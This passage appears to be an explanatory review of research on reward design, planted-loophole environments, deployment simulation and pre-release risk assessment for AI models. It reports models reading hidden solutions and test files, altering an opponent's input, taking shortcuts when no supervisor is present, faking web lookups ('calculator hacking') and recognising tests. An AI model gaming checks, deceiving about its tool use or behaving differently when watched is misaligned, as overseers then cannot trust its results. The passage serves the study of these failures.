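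Some of the most useful scenes looked easy. In one, there were only two other cars on the road, but the current reward made the car crash. The difficult scenes were crowded and rather alike, and the car often handled them well, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with crowding. A designer who builds a suite of harder scenes may therefore be testing the same part of the reward repeatedly.

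Searching for scenes where the car breaks the most rules has a similar limitation. In several of the scenes that experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the seven rules. In some, it narrowly avoided a collision, which a person would notice but which isn't included in a count of collisions.

These tests favoured the method in some ways. The simulated designer's true reward used the same six features as the program. To make the test scenes, He and Dragan narrowed the range of the other cars' starting positions, so the program could have proposed much the same scenes during design. The experts all came from the researchers' own institution.

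### Choosing where an expert should demonstrate

Instead of writing a reward, a person can demonstrate the task and let a program infer the reward, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked where the person should demonstrate it. Their program picks the environment $T$ that solves

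$$\max_{T}\,\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big].$$

Here $R$ ranges over the plausible rewards, $V^{*}_{R,T}$ is the best possible result under $R$, and $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ is the result of policy $\pi$. The inner minimum finds the best compromise between the plausible rewards, and the outer maximum finds the environment where even that compromise loses most. Suppose a goal worth 1 point is equally likely to be at either of two places. If the robot can easily visit both, it loses little from the uncertainty. If the layout lets it reach only one, it loses 0.5 points on average, so the program would select that layout for a demonstration. Unlike He and Dragan's score, this one ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect what the robot should do.

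In a small maze with three goals and some lava, an expert always walked to the nearest goal when the layout was fixed, so the program learned nothing about the other two. When the program could move the walls, it blocked the routes to goals it had already located. After three layouts, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. Three random layouts did not reveal all the goals, and the expert could not solve some of those layouts.

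The advantage was less clear in simulated control tasks. The researchers trained new policies on each learned reward in ten test environments with different walls, gravity or body shapes. Every method had 50 demonstrations in total. A score of 100 matches the expert, and 0 matches random behaviour:

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
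| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |

None of the differences between chosen and random environments is larger than about one and a half standard errors. The most convincing gain in the table is on Hopper, where even random environments did much better than a single environment.

Rewards learned from a well-chosen set of environments also performed worse the more a test environment differed from the original. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this in randomly generated tasks with 50 situations, and losses rose for all three methods as the difference grew.

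They also proved that if the quantity in the formula reaches zero, the average of the plausible rewards produces optimal behaviour in every environment the program could have chosen. This is stronger assurance than passing many tests, but it holds only for those environments, and only if the true reward is among the plausible ones.

### Searching for the worst levels during training

A similar search can help when the reward is correct but the agent might learn the wrong goal from it. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze games, ordinary training failed when too few levels distinguished the true goal from the proxy goal. They also tried methods that look for levels where the agent has high regret and train on those more often. An agent that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese has low regret on average but high regret on any level where the cheese is somewhere else.

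In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method succeeded when 1 percent of levels separated the goals, while ordinary training needed about 10 percent. The strongest method, which was given the best possible score on each level, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. When it estimated the best possible score from experience instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game because the estimates were misleading.

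A search can only select levels in its pool. When no levels distinguished the goals, the methods failed if they could only reuse existing levels or edit them in ways that kept the cheese in the corner. One method could still succeed if its edits could move the cheese.

### Environments with planted loopholes

Researchers can also plant a known flaw, rather than search for an unknown one, and see whether a trained system exploits it. Because they know what to watch for, a program can detect the exploit without a person or another model judging the system's behaviour.

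In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added loopholes to TextArena, a collection of text-based games. They gave language models files to explore alongside each game. Depending on the game, the files included the solution, program code with a bug that made winning easier, or the opponent's private instructions. In some games, the model could also add text to what its opponent saw. The software recorded every use of a loophole.

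Across 12 models and 21 games, the average hacking rate was 17.2 percent, ranging from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one loophole was a poor guide to its rate for another:

| Model | Read the solution | Used the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Altered opponent's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
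| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |

The rates for the bug come from only 25 runs per model, so small differences in that column mean little. But someone who tested GPT-5.4 mini on everything except the bug would have found no hacking. In separate experiments with five models, most hacked more as the games got harder, and forbidding hacking reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic computing tasks. They added a folder called "admin" containing each task's solution and the tests used to mark it, and recorded whenever a model opened those files. They ran five models with no added instruction and with four increasingly specific ones:

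| Model | No instruction | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid any information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read the admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

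The researchers consider the second column the most realistic, because a designer can tell a model not to cheat but can't name a loophole that nobody has found. The last two columns measure how well models obey a specific prohibition, which doesn't help against an unknown flaw. Even a specific prohibition can leave a gap. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that a ban on reading the files in the folder didn't forbid running them.

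The first column is harder to interpret. A note in the folder described the files' purpose but did not forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had used the solution and offered to redo the task without it. The software can detect that a model opened a file, but not whether it meant to cheat. As Roth and colleagues acknowledge for the games, a model may open a file out of curiosity.

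The Terminal Bench rates are lower bounds on all reward hacking in those runs, because the software detects only the planted loopholes. It would count a model as honest if the model passed the tests by exploiting some other weakness in a task. The rates are not lower bounds for ordinary use, where a convenient folder of solutions may be much rarer and the true rate of hacking could be higher or lower.

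Other tests of reward hacking also gave very different results. Roth and colleagues ran four of the five models on two sets of programming tasks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. A model can pass ImpossibleBench only by violating the task's specification. All four models hacked in 78 to 100 percent of cases on ImpossibleBench and in at most 2 percent on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked the most of the four on Terminal Bench and the least on ImpossibleBench.

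### The gridworlds with language models

The AI Safety Gridworlds of 2017 are a set of targeted tests, each built around a known kind of failure. In June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on them, presenting each grid as text. They withheld the goals from the models, partly to make them less likely to recognise environments that had been public for years.

In one grid, the visible reward penalizes the agent for taking a shortcut only while a supervisor is present. The hidden reward penalizes it either way. All four models took the shortcut both with and without the supervisor, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward but 13.39 on the hidden one.

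An agent can also pass such a test by accident. Another grid tests whether an agent avoids a square that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking walked straight onto the square and so got a hidden score of 41.27, about the highest possible, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect. It might have behaved differently in an environment that marked the square more clearly.

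Withholding the goal makes some of the failures ambiguous, since a model may fail to complete laps only because it wasn't told to. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, which was still less than half the score of the Thinking version without that instruction.

They also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible rewards. Before training, these models scored badly on both the visible and hidden rewards, without the gap between them that training later produced. Afterwards, the two largest scored about 22 on the visible reward in the boat race and about zero on the hidden one, because they moved back and forth over one arrow. A longer memory, more detailed credit for individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration did not fix the problem in the grids where the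 researchers tried them. The targeted test was good at detecting this flaw, but only once the models were capable enough to exploit it.

### What it is worth to survive a search

Suppose a flaw shows up in one environment in 1,000. The proxy would have to pass in about 2,300 randomly chosen environments to reduce the odds that the flaw exists by a factor of ten. A single search that would find the flaw nine times out of ten, if it existed, reduces the odds by the same factor when it finds nothing.

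Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much faster a search can be. They trained a network to predict failures from earlier, clumsier versions of the same agent, then started the finished agent in the situations with the highest predicted risk. The table gives the median number of attempts needed to find a failure, for five agents per task:

| Task | Random testing | Targeted search |
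|---|---|---|
| Simulated car hits a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Simulated humanoid falls over | 110,000 | 33 |

The humanoid had trained for only 300,000 attempts, so random testing could easily have needed a third as many to find one fall. The search works if the finished agent fails in ways similar to its earlier versions. It would be much less useful against a loophole that only a more capable agent can find.

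Finding a failure in 5 attempts doesn't mean that the car crashes in a fifth of ordinary drives. To recover the ordinary failure rate, Uesato and colleagues weighted each failure by how often its starting situation occurs in normal use compared with how often the search chose it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability of situation $x_i$ in normal use, $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the search, and $c_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose icy bends make up 0.1 percent of normal driving but half of 400 tests, and the car crashes in 40 of those 200 icy tests and nowhere else. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.002/400, or 0.02 percent. This calculation only works if we know how common icy bends are in normal driving and the search has some chance of selecting every situation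 where the car could fail. None of the reward-design or planted-loophole studies above had such frequencies for real use, so their results can't be converted this way.

Software engineers have long separated testing that looks for defects to remove from testing that measures how reliable the software is. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, call the first debug testing and the second operational testing. Operational testing requires random selection from normal use, but debug testing does not.

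Many suites of environments are poor both at exposing flaws in a reward and at giving confidence when no flaw appears. Choosing a few racing games, a few mazes and a few robot tasks is close to partition testing, which divides the possible inputs into classes and samples from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1988), in *Partition testing does not inspire confidence*, found that this beats random testing only when the classes are narrowly based on expected faults and failure is fairly likely, and that it adds little confidence when the tests succeed. Game genres don't meet the first condition, because they are not based on the ways a reward might be wrong.

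The figure of nine times out of ten is also hard to justify for a real search. A designer could estimate it by planting known errors in copies of the reward and counting how many the search finds. But a search may be much better at finding errors that somebody has thought of than at finding others.

### When lava is not on the list

The lava map was worth 0.72 bits because the two hypotheses differed about lava. If the program's list of features contains only dirt, grass and target, as Alice's did, no plausible reward depends on lava. The two hypotheses then become one, and the map's score falls to zero. The program might still propose a map with lava, but only because of something else in it, such as how its grass is arranged.

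If that happened, and Alice saw the robot walk into the lava, she could add lava as a feature. He and Dragan say the program would then reinterpret all her earlier rewards with the extra feature included. Those rewards would still contain no information about lava, so the program would begin to favour maps where the robot has to choose whether to cross it. One lucky observation could therefore redirect the search, but only if someone recognises the problem and the pool includes maps with lava. He and Dragan say that their method works best when the pool covers everything the robot will meet after release, and that otherwise unexpected failures remain possible.

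Random testing in real use has the advantage of not depending on anyone's list. If 1 percent of the places where the robot will work contain lava, 54 random visits have about a 42 percent chance of including at least one. A designer could reasonably spend most of a test budget on targeted search and keep some for random samples of real use, with people watching for anything that looks wrong. Anything they find should go on the list for the next search.

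## What tests before release can say about behaviour after it

Nobody can sample real use of a system before its release, but a chatbot's developer has a close substitute: the conversations people had with the previous model. In June 2026 OpenAI described how it replays such conversations with a new model to forecast its behaviour, and compared the forecasts with what the model did after release.

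Companies train these models on a mixture of proxies, including reward models, user ratings and automatic checks. A test of the finished model can reveal whether these proxies together produced unwanted behaviour, but it doesn't identify which one was at fault. How much it reveals depends on how closely the test resembles real use.

### Where test suites and real use differ

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives three reasons why ordinary safety tests are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave. The tests may not cover the uses that bring out a fault, their prompts may be unlike the ones people normally write, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

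Good results on a test suite give some reason to hope that a model also lacks faults the suite doesn't cover. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, ran 24 models through 904 scenarios designed to pressure them. Models that did well in one category, such as honesty, tended to do well in the others. Self-preservation was an exception, since models that scored higher on it tended to score lower overall. But a pattern across models is weak evidence that any one model is free of a fault that a mistake in its training introduced.

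Testers often choose unrepresentative prompts deliberately, because they are looking for failures. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model in Petrova and Burden's study, did not earn a pass in 10 percent of the scenarios, but that doesn't mean a tenth of its ordinary conversations go wrong.

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with a user. OpenAI says this has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Ivanov reports in a forum post that the testing group Apollo Research cited this as a reason it could not properly evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the results cannot put an upper limit on its failure rate in use, however many tests it passes.

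### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting that imitates the real product.
3. An automatic audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking.
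4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, settles on a grading instruction for each item and measures how often each one occurs. Those rates are the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI applies the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compares the results.

A bound on the failure rate requires independent sampling, and the random draw in step 1 comes much closer to that than a hand-built suite does. But the sample represents the old model's users, and the simulation stops after one reply, so it leaves out how people would react to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

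They tested the method on the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The sample included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and left out business accounts, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. A GPT-5 model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate speech or encouraging a user's delusions, and nine involved misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

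### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a set of "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues tested whether these prompts or the simulation better predicted if each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new release. They compared the two methods on nine kinds of harmful content over three releases, which gave 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times. Over all 27 cases the gap was smaller, at 20 against 16.

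Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. None of the four models gave an unsafe answer to the prompts on that subject, so the prompts predicted no change at each release. In real use, the rate of unsafe extremist content went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted all three changes correctly, although its rates were so low that they probably rest on a handful of replies.

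The simulation also forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The high correlation is limited evidence of accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and even a crude forecast would capture such large differences. For example, GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies and gave unsafe help with self-harm in about 4.

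Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a tougher baseline, a forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2. They had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this baseline. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score on the preregistered test was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most. It was closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, dividing the cases this way favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. Nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

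Also, only some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before the model's release. OpenAI filed a first set before release, on 6 March 2026. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team later corrected two errors that had both made the simulation look better. In the final comparison, the simulation's forecasts were closer to the outcomes than those from challenging prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes. With the forecasts from before release, the simulation was closer for 7 of 9, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

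### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but acts as if it had looked something up. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. In a passage that the forum user Jayjader quotes, OpenAI traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Using the tool was a proxy for doing research, and the model learned to use the tool without doing the research.

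When Williams and colleagues later replayed old GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, their audit found calculator hacking, so the method would have revealed it before release. This is the study's most encouraging result, because nobody had to think of the behaviour in advance. Old conversations can expose a new fault if they contain the situations that trigger it, and people were already asking GPT-5 questions that involved arithmetic. But this is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour, and it came after the fact.

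The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, so OpenAI would have expected the problem to nearly disappear. The rate instead rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. A prediction of no change would have been closer, off by a factor of 3.2.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated setting. That difference explained most of the largest errors. They estimate that without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the real product. They have since corrected this, but only forecasts for a later model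 can confirm that the correction was enough.

Tools will probably remain the hardest part to imitate. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions that depend on files and websites as they were at the time, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools. In trials on conversations between its own staff and a coding agent, a third model compared real and simulated runs to identify the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated run only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about the rate expected from guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

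### Whether models recognise the simulation

Williams and colleagues measured in three ways whether GPT-5.2 recognised that it was being tested. They had a second copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and decide whether it was real or a test. They also searched the first copy's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for any reasoning about how its overseers worked, which they call metagaming.

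| Source of the conversations | Second copy decided it was a test | Reasoning mentions a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The second copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a particular file. A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The last two columns are therefore more worrying than the first, although they miss any awareness that the model doesn't write down.

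The simulated conversations in the table came from GPT-5.2's past use, so GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies itself. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation that another model began, and it might notice. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are reassuring on this point, because when GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned being in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use.

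### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues ran three of their models on 100,000 of these. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. With WildChat, they were right 63.9 percent of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given way, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

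*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that WildChat conversations triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. But estimates from WildChat were much less accurate for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and long tasks. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting.

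Sheahan and Carroll then had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an automated tool that tries to provoke serious misbehaviour, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.973). This may mean that ordinary conversations can reveal which models are prone to serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll also consider that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, and they don't know which explanation is right. If the second is right, neither ranking would provide much evidence about rare and serious failures.

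### Failures too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Behaviour slightly rarer than that could still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million conversations.

Detecting a new kind of misbehaviour takes more data than counting a known one. OpenAI audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release and found no new kind. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of any one new kind at about 0.0004 percent. OpenAI claimed a higher limit, 0.003 percent, because it assumed that the sample had to contain at least ten examples of a behaviour for the audit to detect it reliably, and because it allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

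*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test of limited size. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might still comply once in 10,000 attempts. The paper therefore estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, rather than only recording a pass or a failure. The estimate can show how close the model came to failing even if it passed every test.

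Most of the danger usually comes from the riskiest queries, and a larger deployment will include riskier ones. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

and estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this pattern.

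Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and estimates each one's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the failure being tested for. One query in 100 has a probability above $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$, so the exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about $10^{-2}$, or 1 percent, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10 percent. The developer would then have reason to expect failures after release even if none occurred in testing.

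A deployment can also be risky when each query is very unlikely to fail. If 100,000 queries each have an independent one-in-100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated up to 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them and checked the forecasts against the rest. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much further off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten, was off by a factor of about 250. It underestimated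 the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the main method.

Most of these results concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but not what a developer cares about most. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model answer each query at least 100 times and checked for useful instructions. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would produce such instructions more than half the time.

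The method assumes that future queries come from the same population as the test queries. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries, by a factor of up to 1,000, and they note that attackers may adapt and that people may put a model to new uses. The method also can't predict a fault if none of the 1,000 test queries comes near triggering it, because their elicitation probabilities then contain no trend for that fault. OpenAI likewise regards its simulation as an addition to hostile testing and targeted searches, such as environments with planted loopholes.

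### Testing a model and testing a product

In a position paper from May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, object to most current testing on more general grounds. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $M$ is the model, $S$ is everything built around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and $C$ is the context, including the users and whoever oversees the system. Two hospitals might use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other has instructed it to ask about the patient's allergies and current medicines before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone gives the same result for both, so it can't determine how either system will behave.

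They divide the evidence into four levels: the model itself, its responses to fixed prompts, its interaction with a user over several turns, and its deployment in a real workplace with rules and oversight. They argue that a claim about one level needs evidence from that level, and that most existing tests go no further than responses to fixed prompts.

Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders examine 16 well-known benchmarks for eight features that matter in deployment. None of the benchmarks measured whether a model helps its user check the answer, and only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works. The researchers drew the eight features from research on how people work with computers, including some of their own, and they accept that a different list would give a different audit.

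They also ran an experiment with three models, four sets of instructions and 180 conversations. Instructions that asked the model to help users check its answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for doing so from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 with every set of instructions. A result from one model and one set of instructions may therefore not hold when either changes. But with only 15 conversations for each combination, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on GPT-4o.

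The best reply to Vishwarupe and colleagues is that tests before release can still provide evidence about behaviour after it, even if their argument rules out proof. Developers can measure how much the surroundings change a model's behaviour, and they can test the model inside a close imitation of the product. Deployment simulation does this, and half of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5. Vishwarupe and colleagues would probably agree, since they recommend keeping the surroundings fixed during tests and stating which deployments the results cover. OpenAI's results also support their main point, because the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real settings, even though the model was the same.

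They also answer the objection that companies already test their products on real users. They say that clicks and repeat visits measure whether a system serves the company's goals, which may not be the user's. For example, users in the A/B test of the GPT-4o update seemed to like the model that turned out to be sycophantic.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such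 harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

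Doubt about the methods weakens even a good result. Suppose Anthropic's checks would look reassuring 95 percent of the time if the risk were low, and 60 percent of the time if it were high. A reassuring result then shifts the odds towards low risk by a factor of only 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. (These numbers are invented, since METR gave no such estimates.)

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in its current ones. A designer makes the same kind of inference when they expect a reward that worked in past environments to work in a new one. Anthropic also gives reasons for caution, including that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Either would make the earlier models a poor guide to the current ones. Limited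 capability, the reason METR relied on most, will also stop applying as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change while Anthropic reviewed their text.

### What a release decision should state

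A developer who cites test results as a reason to release a model should say enough for others to judge how far those results extend. Five items matter most, and the GPT-5.4 forecasts show what they might look like:

| Item | In the GPT-5.4 forecasts |
|---|---|
| Population sampled | Conversations with GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, without business accounts, coding agents or attached files |
| How success was judged | A GPT-5 model graded one reply at a time for 20 kinds of misbehaviour |
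| Reuse of the tests | One revision of the simulation before the team saw the outcomes, and two corrections afterwards |
| Optimisation pressure | Williams and colleagues give no details of GPT-5.4's rewards or how long it trained on them |
| What would trigger a new test | No fixed rule, but OpenAI warns that new tools, product changes, world events and seasons can make old conversations unrepresentative |

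How a grader reaches its verdicts deserves more attention than it usually gets. Petrova and Burden compared their AI judge with human raters on 50 scenarios and found that the scores agreed well (a correlation of 0.84). But the judge and the humans hardly agreed on which specific faults had occurred (0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). A judge that gives the right scores for the wrong reasons may score incorrectly when a new model fails in a new way.

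It is hard for outsiders to assess whether a test has been reused. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Deployment simulation has an advantage because people start new conversations every day. If OpenAI changes a model after seeing its simulated replies, it can test the new version on conversations that played no part in the change. But the graders stay the same, so repeated revisions could still produce a model whose faults the graders miss.

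A statement about optimisation pressure should cover the rewards used in training, how long the model trained on them and how its abilities compare with those of earlier models. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the previous model had a good record because its reward was sound or because the model was too weak to exploit a bad one.

Developers can also test models at times other than release. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models, though changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than a single assessment when a model comes out. After failures by a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and wrote new tests based on those failures.

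A developer can also set limits in advance on what a result covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also hold for later models, but only within a stated scope. A forecast can have a numerical limit. For example, OpenAI could have promised to investigate whenever a real rate was more than three times its forecast. GPT-5.4 would then have triggered an investigation for three of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour: calculator hacking, extremist content and encouraging users to depend on the model emotionally.
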